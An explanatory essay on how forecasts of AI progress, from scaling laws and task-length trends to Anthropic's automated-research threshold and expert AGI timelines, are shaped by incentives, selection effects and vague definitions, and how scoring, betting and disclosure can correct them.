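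The last international roadmap came out in 2016. Smaller transistors had stopped bringing the old gains in speed and power use about a decade earlier. Each new factory cost billions of dollars, and only a few companies could still afford to build the most advanced ones. A group that small can also make deals directly instead of relying on a public forecast. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced printing machines, and help pay for its research. Engineers have kept fitting more transistors on chips since 2016, but the industry's belief in the curve was not enough to keep progress on the old schedule.

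### Scaling laws

The nearest equivalent to Moore's law in AI is the scaling law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as developers make it larger and train it with more data and computing power. In their results, ten times the computing power cut the error by about 11%.

AI companies use scaling laws to plan their largest projects. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computation. A company can therefore test a design at low cost before paying to train the full-sized model. The trade association in the example didn't have this kind of technical knowledge. But a scaling law predicts a model's error, and forecasting that a larger model will do an accountant's work also requires an assumption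 about what a model with lower error can do.

People outside the labs plan around the same expectation. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, tells customers that there are now three scaling laws, covering initial training, later training, and the time a model spends working on an answer. All three require more chips. Like Moore in 1965, he is describing a trend that his customers help continue by buying his product. Sam Altman wrote in February 2025 that people could apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" on AI and keep getting predictable gains.

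But nobody publishes a roadmap for AI. Chipmakers could tell their suppliers which dimensions to expect in a given year, whereas AI companies keep most of their training plans secret and compete for the same scarce chips. They share a belief about what more computing power will do, but each sets its own timetable.

The belief has already led several developers into an expensive mistake. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that developers should use additional computing power mostly to build larger models, and much less of it to train on more text, so laboratories built very large models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that such models had been trained on far too little text for their size. Their own model, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), outperformed a DeepMind model with 280 billion that had used about the same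 computing power.

Sarma and colleagues consider growth in computing power a highly robust signal about the future of AI, but they rate the robustness of scaling laws as only medium, because the laws may break if developers change their methods. They also warn that forecasters and laboratories are likely to make the same errors because they share friends and incentives. Optimistic forecasts bring in money and staff, which may speed AI up, while pessimistic ones may slow it down or make people complacent. They don't think this influence is bad in itself, since a shared forecast can help people plan safety research, power supplies and regulation. They cite Moore's law as a forecast that coordinated an industry, but offer no comparable case from AI.

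### Task length as a signal

METR's measure of task length, based mostly on software tasks, is easier for outsiders to use because it describes something an AI can do. Sarma and colleagues reported that the length of task AI could complete had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project extended that trend to help estimate when an automated programmer would arrive. Sarma and colleagues propose that government officials reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is decades away if AI can complete several-week software projects without help. They also want officials to track the measure continuously, because yearly assessments would be too slow if progress is fast.

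The trend gives a rough idea of when that could happen. AI reached three-hour tasks at 80% reliability in April 2026. A three-week project takes about 120 working hours, which is 40 times as long, or a little over five doublings. AI would reach that length around May 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, or around January 2028 if each takes four, which is closer to the recent pace. A government that adopted this trigger would have a rough range of dates to prepare for.

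People have used task length to make forecasts and propose warning signs. There is less evidence that laboratories and their suppliers plan around it as chipmakers planned around transistor counts, and doing so might work badly. A chipmaker has to put more transistors on a chip to hit its target, but an AI company could raise its score by training models on tasks like METR's without making them much better at ordinary jobs. Sarma and colleagues describe this problem, known as Goodhart's law, as a main reason AI benchmarks lose their usefulness.

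### A date for an automated researcher

In October 2025 Altman announced OpenAI's internal goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said that OpenAI might "totally fail" to meet the second goal but that the public should know about it. In September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built the intern and was still aiming for March 2028.

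OpenAI has set a precise date for its automated researcher but has defined the system only loosely. In 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described it as a system that could deliver larger research projects on its own, but he didn't specify how large the projects would be or how often it would have to succeed. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the goal, as it did with the intern, whereas any customer with a good microscope could check whether a chipmaker had reached the line width on the roadmap.

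Even so, the goal is useful to people who have to be ready at the same time. OpenAI's staff and the companies that supply its computing power can work backwards from it. A researcher who studies how to check an AI's scientific work now knows that OpenAI may need a method in about 15 months.

The five firms gained from one another's investments, but if OpenAI builds an automated researcher first, its competitors may lose customers and staff. Competitors who believe OpenAI's target date have a reason to hurry, and a public target can speed all of them up, including companies that would rather go more slowly if everyone else did.

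### Anthropic's threshold

A developer's caution, like a firm's investment, can depend on what others do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safety while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates the precautions it plans to take whatever anyone else does from stronger ones it recommends to the whole industry. It aims to follow the stronger ones when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

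A credible public sign that danger was close could make each company more confident that the others would act. One possible sign is Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The company considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

Anthropic defines the acceleration as progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. One year would then bring as much progress as two years at the old rate. If a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind its models by 9, counting better methods as well as more chips, a doubled year would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must also plausibly account for a substantial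 part of the change.

The policy applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" this doubling. The company's statements in 2026 show how much depends on the words "or expect." *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with a bot, compares successive versions of Anthropic's share prospectus with its safety documents.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said about the acceleration |
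|---|---|
| August | It is below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | The company may not recognise a large acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | This has happened before, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | The company has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

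The last two statements are consistent, since one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

A rule triggered by observed progress always takes effect late. Suppose a company's rate of progress doubles on 1 January, and it needs six months of results to be sure. By 1 July, when the rule takes effect, the company has made what used to be a year's progress, and its precautions are behind by that much. A rule triggered by expected progress could have taken effect the previous December, but only if the company's forecast was good. Such a rule will also sometimes raise false alarms.

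It can also be hard to tell whether a threshold has already been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private version of Anthropic's August report implied an acceleration of 1.97, just short of the policy's threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then.

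METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Evaluators who chose different analyses could disagree in good faith about whether the company had observed a doubling.

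Outsiders can at least argue about these numbers, but Zinner points out that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts of how future models would score. A company that wanted to avoid extra work could delay declaring that it expected a doubling, and one that wanted to impress investors could declare it early. Without the forecasts, outsiders cannot tell whether either has happened.

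The forecast could also be self-defeating if Anthropic's response to it prevented the expected doubling. That is unlikely, because none of the measures Anthropic plans to take at the threshold requires it to slow its research. It plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, attempt ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour more thoroughly and publish reports for outside review.

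The announcement was also a weak signal to other companies. In the example, the forecast worked because each firm knew that the others had read it. Anthropic published its determination in an amended prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Rivals will have read the prospectus, but they can't check the forecast behind it. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers, so the evidence most likely to persuade competitors that the danger was close might also have helped them speed up their own work.

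## How do these uses change what forecasts say?

Anyone who raises money, hires staff or campaigns with a forecast may find, like Anthropic with its threshold, that some dates serve their purpose better than others. Economists noticed this problem in their own profession, where it is easier to study because growth figures come out every year.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, asked whether professional forecasters say what they believe. In their model, all forecasters have the same information and know the true odds of each outcome. Some customers follow the forecasters closely, while others come only occasionally and choose whoever did best last time. Forecasters who give the same figure as everyone else can't stand out even when they are right, so they gain by giving a different one. Their predictions end up spread across the possible outcomes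 in proportion to the true odds, although they all expect the same thing.

### Ten forecasters with one belief

Suppose ten forecasters all think there is a 10% chance of AGI within 5 years, a 30% chance that it takes 5 to 20 years, and a 60% chance that it takes longer. Each names one of these periods, and those who are right share a prize of 1.

If all ten said "later", the answer they think most likely, each would expect to win 0.6 ÷ 10 = 0.06. Someone who switched to "within 5 years" would probably be wrong, but she would expect 0.1 because she wouldn't have to share the prize. People keep switching until one says "within 5 years", three say "5 to 20 years" and six say "later". Everyone then expects 0.1, and anyone who switched would expect less.

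Suppose newspapers and investors pay more attention to near dates, so that each person who says "within 5 years" gets an extra 0.125 whether or not the forecast comes true.

| Answer | Shared belief | Forecasters, prize only | Each expects | Forecasters, prize and bonus | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.1 ÷ 4 + 0.125 = 0.15 |
| 5 to 20 years | 30% | 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 |
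| Later | 60% | 6 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.15 |

A fifth person who said "within 5 years" would expect only 0.145, so only four people give that answer. A reader who estimated the chance of AGI within 5 years from the share of people predicting it would have said 10% before the bonus and 40% after. The median answer would have moved from "later" to "5 to 20 years", although nobody had changed their mind. The bonus has to be fairly large, since one below 0.05 wouldn't attract even a second person.

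Laster and colleagues tested the idea on twenty years of American growth forecasts in the working paper version of *Rational bias in macroeconomic forecasts*. They found that the consensus was more accurate than virtually every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly strayed far from it. Their model predicts that forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity will stray furthest, and the differences between industries fit this prediction.

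Other causes can produce similar forecasts. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that a forecast can look biased because mistakes in one direction are worse for the forecaster than mistakes in the other. The same could easily apply to warnings. Someone who thinks warning people a year too late does nine times as much harm as warning them a year too soon should name the date by which she thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. In the example, that date is five years away, and she would name it even without a bonus. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, a later study of how economic forecasters revise their predictions, also treats strategic motives as only one possible explanation of their behavior.

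Unlike the forecasters in the model, real forecasters disagree, can state probabilities instead of picking a period, and may lose their reputation when they are wrong. They also don't know the true odds for AGI, so a spread of answers may just reflect a shared mistake. The prize for saying "later" would arrive decades from now, which makes it worth less today and favours near dates even without a bonus. Most importantly, all ten forecasters in the model have to answer. In AI, people who expect AGI soon may speak while others keep quiet, and the public record would then lean early even if everyone in it was sincere.

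### Company leaders and everyone else

The heads of AI companies tend to give earlier dates than other experts. Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that some of them expected AGI within one to four years. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected much less progress than these company heads did. Gizmodo reported the contrast under the headline *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The Economist suspected that some of the grandest claims came "with at least one eye on marketing" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

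The gap fits the idea that people gain by predicting near dates. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic difference between the forecasts of the industry professionals on its panel and those of the computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. This suggests that working in the industry isn't enough to make someone predict earlier dates. The pressure may fall mainly on the few people who speak to investors, or the founders of AI companies may have been unusually optimistic to begin with.

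People can also overrate AI when they have no incentive to. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that the AI tools of the time had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Sarma and colleagues point out that much of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from what researchers at the leading companies say about their own work. Those researchers have an incentive to stress AI's contribution, but the trial suggests that they might misjudge it even without one.

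### Who speaks

AI Impacts, the research group behind the large surveys of AI researchers, reworked the database that Armstrong and Sotala used. It estimated the first year in which each person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not, and grouped them by field. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the medians for predictions made since 2000, and the group's page on selection bias gives the number of predictions.

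| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The last two groups are too small to tell us much. The 18-year gap between the two groups of researchers matters more, because most "expert predictions" mix them, and the proportions can move the median by almost two decades. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) suggests several explanations for the gap. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own project will take, as most people do. They may know something the other researchers don't know yet. Or optimists may be more likely to choose AGI as a career, in which case AGI researchers would give earlier dates even if everyone were equally reasonable and well informed.

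Grace worked out how the graph of predictions should look under each explanation, and concluded that the graphs would be similar and would all roughly fit the data. AI Impacts nevertheless judged that experts' dates were probably too early, perhaps by decades. That judgement looks weaker now that so many forecasts of AI progress have turned out too late. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, the optimists' median will have been about right, which would suggest that their early dates reflected expertise more than bias.

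People who volunteer a prediction also differ from people who answer a survey. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar groups and found that the surveys gave dates roughly zero to two decades later. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts the difference between the medians at less than a decade. The comparison was rough and controlled for very little, but a difference in this direction makes sense. Writing a book about AI takes years, and few people would spend them on a book predicting little change. A survey takes minutes, is usually anonymous, and asks everybody the same questions. Its results can still be skewed if only enthusiasts reply, but Grace, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues checked for this in their 2023 survey and found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

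Interview studies can't offer the same assurance. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to be interviewed. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations and personal contacts, and others had published on self-improving AI. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but this is weak evidence of how many of their colleagues would agree. The study is more useful for comparing its participants. Those from universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those from the leading companies, as we would expect if believers tend to leave universities for the companies.

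### What the doubters didn't say

Doubters can be left out of the record even when they state their views. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that by 2029 no computer would have passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince judges that it is human. The database recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction of AI and left out Kapor's, though both men had taken a position on 2029. The compilers did something similar with a group of people who had apparently said whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. They recorded the "within 70 years" answers as predictions and dropped the others. If the question had been about 30 years, the database would have shown a group of 30-year predictions instead.

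AI Impacts fixed much of this, but it also describes a version that nobody can fix. Suppose ten authors write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will describe it, because it is part of the world they are writing about. The other five will write about something else, so a later reader will find five forecasts of AI by 2050 and no sign of disagreement.

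Journalists and commentators make a further selection when they report forecasts. The 2023 survey gave 2047 as the date for machines that beat people at every task and 2116 for the automation of every job. *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a post on LessWrong, notes that most reports mention only the earlier date. Combining the two sets of answers would give about 2073. Reporting only the earlier date can give the impression that the field expects full automation in the 2040s, even when researchers are quoted accurately.

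### One word for several machines

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI or something close to it, including OpenAI's and the AI Futures Project's. A group led by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, scores AI on ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27% and its GPT-5 57%. Forecasters may also have different moments in mind. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" may mean the first such system inside a laboratory, and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may agree with her.

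Published dates vary with the definition used. Early in 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a date of about 2033, using a test that sets a lower bar than most definitions. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a system that could outperform 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. A company that wants a near date and a sceptic who wants a distant one can therefore each quote a respectable source without mentioning the definition.

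Vagueness is most useful to a speaker who wants a claim to sound large now and be easy to defend later. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) calls this "glosslighting". A term such as "alignment" suggests harmony between AI and human values, but in technical work it often means training a model to score well on a narrow measure. The speaker benefits from the broad meaning and can fall back on the narrow one if somebody objects. The paper adds that this doesn't require deliberate deceit. Speakers may sincerely hold one meaning while investors hear another, and nobody gains by clearing up the difference.

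Their objection to the word "reasoning" for models that write intermediate steps before answering is weaker now that such models have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Their argument applies better to "AGI", because the broad meaning (a machine that can do everything) and the narrow one (a machine that passes a certain test) may be reached years apart. When billions of dollars depended on the term, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced it with a date.

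Definitions affect decisions as well as headlines. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Reasons to name a late date

The same ten forecasters can also show the effect of ridicule. Suppose there is no bonus, but anyone who says "within 5 years" loses 0.02 because colleagues think her a crank. The one person giving that answer now expects 0.08. If she joins the six who say "later", she expects 0.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.086, so she moves. The answers become 0, 3 and 7. A reader would conclude that no expert sees any chance of AGI within 5 years, although all ten put the chance at 10%. A penalty of less than 0.02 is enough to remove the only person from the near date, whereas adding one person took a bonus of more than 0.05.

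AI researchers had reason to fear this kind of penalty. One participant in a 2019 LessWrong discussion argued that for much of the field's history, long timelines were the respectable view and short ones sounded like hype. Researchers who had lived through an AI winter worried that the field would lose credibility and funding if another bubble burst. In late 2018, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, were still telling the press that AGI was nowhere close. Krueger's account of extinction as a taboo subject describes similar pressure on people who worried about the dangers.

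Secrecy also keeps some forecasts of early AGI out of the public record. Someone who expects AGI soon because they think two particular techniques would work well together has a good reason not to publish the argument, since a reader might try combining them. A student who hopes to advise a government may keep quiet about any unusual opinion.

AI Impacts found that anonymous surveys gave later dates for AGI than public statements did, the opposite of what we would expect if researchers who privately expected AGI soon were hiding it in public. But the comparison leaves out people who are too worried to make any public statement, so it shows only that those who do speak aren't, on the whole, giving later dates than they believe.

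Scored tournaments offer better evidence, because forecasters there have something to gain from being right and little to fear from sounding odd, but their forecasts were still too late. In 2022, according to Gizmodo, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and it did so in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three well-known tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that superforecasters' 2022 predictions about the computing power used in training soon proved wrong. Fear of looking foolish may have made some public forecasts too late, but ordinary misjudgement was enough to cause the same error in these tournaments.

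### "The AI Timelines Scam"

The best-known case that timelines are too short is Jessica Taylor's 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. Taylor, who now grades AI predictions every year, argued that there were strong pressures towards short timelines whether or not AI was close. Optimistic projects attract more money, and fear of falling behind a rival justifies spending. Organisations that expect AGI soon may say that their reasons are too dangerous to publish, which makes the claim impossible to check. She also thought that the field punished its critics, and cited hostile replies to Gary Marcus on Twitter. She mentioned a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, within ten years, as a sign of how far the distortion had spread.

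Scott Alexander, who six years later helped to write *AI 2027*, disagreed with Taylor in the comments. He objected to using "lie" and "scam" to describe people who honestly report conclusions affected by unconscious bias. He granted that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for non-profits, and that few had taken their dates from industry. He added that some fields, such as religion, were biased towards believing that AI would never come, and that they would be no better a guide. His main complaint was that Taylor had listed pressures in only one direction. He argued that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines, or about bias in favour of either American political party.

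Taylor answered that a scam doesn't depend on intent, since Bernie Madoff ran a pyramid scheme whether or not he was fully aware of it. The model of ten forecasters partly supports this, because a reward can distort the overall picture without any plan to deceive. But calling something a scam also accuses people, and the model doesn't justify that. Taylor agreed that there were also pressures towards longer timelines and said that an analyst could model them along with the rest. She hadn't done so in the essay, so it couldn't establish whether the net pressure was towards shorter or longer timelines.

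Sarah Constantin, a writer who also took part, thought Alexander was too generous to non-profits. Universities and think tanks sell knowledge, and people want more of it when they believe a new technology brings great opportunities and risks. She thought this gave them even more reason than businesses to call a technology extremely dangerous. She added that AI might still bring great opportunities and risks. Her argument extends the suspicion to most people who publish AI timelines, including those who publish them as a warning.

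Another commenter noted Taylor's statement that she would have written a very different post, or none at all, if she had found the technical arguments for near AGI convincing. So readers saw an essay about bias because its author disagreed with short timelines. This is the same selection that AI Impacts describes, but in the other direction.

### From "they benefit" to "it is false"

Taylor said she wasn't arguing that the opposite of whatever businesses believe must be true. Many people do argue this about AI companies, but a self-interested forecast can still be weak evidence for what it predicts. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI within 5 years, and the head of an AI company announces that it will arrive in that time. If company heads say this 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the investor should raise her estimate to about 14%.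 If they are equally likely to say it either way, she should stay at 10%. She should lower her estimate only if they are more likely to announce a near date when AGI is far away than when it is close. If a scientist with nothing to gain would say the same thing 60% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, hearing it from the scientist should raise her estimate from 10% to about 57%.

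In Todd's scoring of the 2025 and 2026 record, company leaders, who had the most to gain, came closer than the experts, the superforecasters or the public. Some of the leaders, including Musk and Amodei, still missed dates. Todd's lenient rule about lateness helped the leaders, but it doesn't explain why the groups without a stake were so far behind events.

The simple suspicion that forecasts follow the forecaster's interests doesn't fit non-profits either. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that compared the computing power available for AI with that of the human brain. By Constantin's argument, an organisation that funded work on the dangers of AI should have wanted an early date. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI has since progressed faster than Cotra's model assumed, and versions updated with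 newer trends give about 2030.

One participant in the 2019 exchange had expected the excitement over AI to end in a crash. Six years later, the same commenter wrote that the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been "straightforwardly directionally correct" that people were underrating AI, but still thought that some of them argued badly.

These results cover benchmarks, mathematics and revenue over a couple of years. Someone who had rejected the forecasts because of the forecasters' motives would have been badly wrong about the past two years. But the results don't show that company leaders are right about when AGI will arrive, and a leader who was only slightly optimistic about the next test may be far too optimistic about the next decade.

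### What scoring, betting and disclosure can repair

Scoring forecasts can remove the advantage of standing out if the scoring rule rewards honest probabilities. One common rule sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of AGI within 5 years is 10%. If she says 10%, her expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. If she says 40%, it is 0.1 × 0.6² + 0.9 × 0.4², or 0.18. She will therefore say 10% if she cares only about her score, but she will still exaggerate if the publicity from saying 40% is worth more to her than the extra 0.09 penalty. A contest that rewards only the winner also gives forecasters a reason to stray from the crowd. Forecasts can't be scored until the outcome is known.

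Bets make exaggeration expensive immediately, but they work badly over long periods. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract for 50 cents that pays a dollar in ten years if AGI has arrived by then, and pays no interest. Someone who could earn 4% a year elsewhere should value that future dollar at about 68 cents, so she should buy the contract only if she thinks the chance of AGI is above 74%. Someone who is 60% sure won't buy, even though she thinks AGI is more likely than the price implies. Sarma and colleagues add that in markets with little trading, rich participants with stakes in AI could move the price to influence what people believe about timelines.

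Another problem with betting on a catastrophe is that the winner couldn't collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on the dangers of AI, avoided this by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 2030.

Forecasters can keep definitions from shifting by stating a test in advance. Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on detailed rules, under which three judges would each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, so neither of them can later claim to have meant a different test. But a precise test usually covers less than the word it stands for. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the dates on prediction markets earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions, because a narrower target is easier to reach. Headline writers can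 also still replace the test with "AGI".

Disclosure helps readers see which claims need more checking. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark behind several forecasts that have since been scored, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 results. Sarma and colleagues count this among the reasons the field needs clearer disclosure. Knowing about the funding wouldn't have shown whether the score was inflated, but it would have given people a reason to ask. Disclosure doesn't reduce the incentive to exaggerate, and readers who treat any interest in the outcome as proof that a claim is wrong may misuse it.

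Independent institutions can change the incentive, because a forecaster who doesn't work for an AI company has less to gain from its share price. Sarma and colleagues want universities, government bodies, charities and other organisations with no ties to the companies to test influential forecasting models in parallel. They recommend more public and charitable money for independent evaluation, and list RAND, their employer, among the organisations that already do some of it, so their employer could benefit from the recommendation. This is a reason to have several such institutions with different funders, so that one can catch another's mistakes.

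Even a forecast that meets all these conditions can still be used to persuade, because someone chooses the question, the publication date and the opening sentence. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panel had actually estimated what share of its own members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. An expert could have answered 23% while thinking rapid progress very unlikely, if they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and most would choose something slower. Readers caught the mistake, and the institute corrected it.

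They could find the mistake because the institute had printed the exact wording of the question. Three months later the institute published a survey on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' answers, and that the summary gave a very different impression from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in disputing predictions that AI will soon replace them, but anyone can check its objection against the full report.
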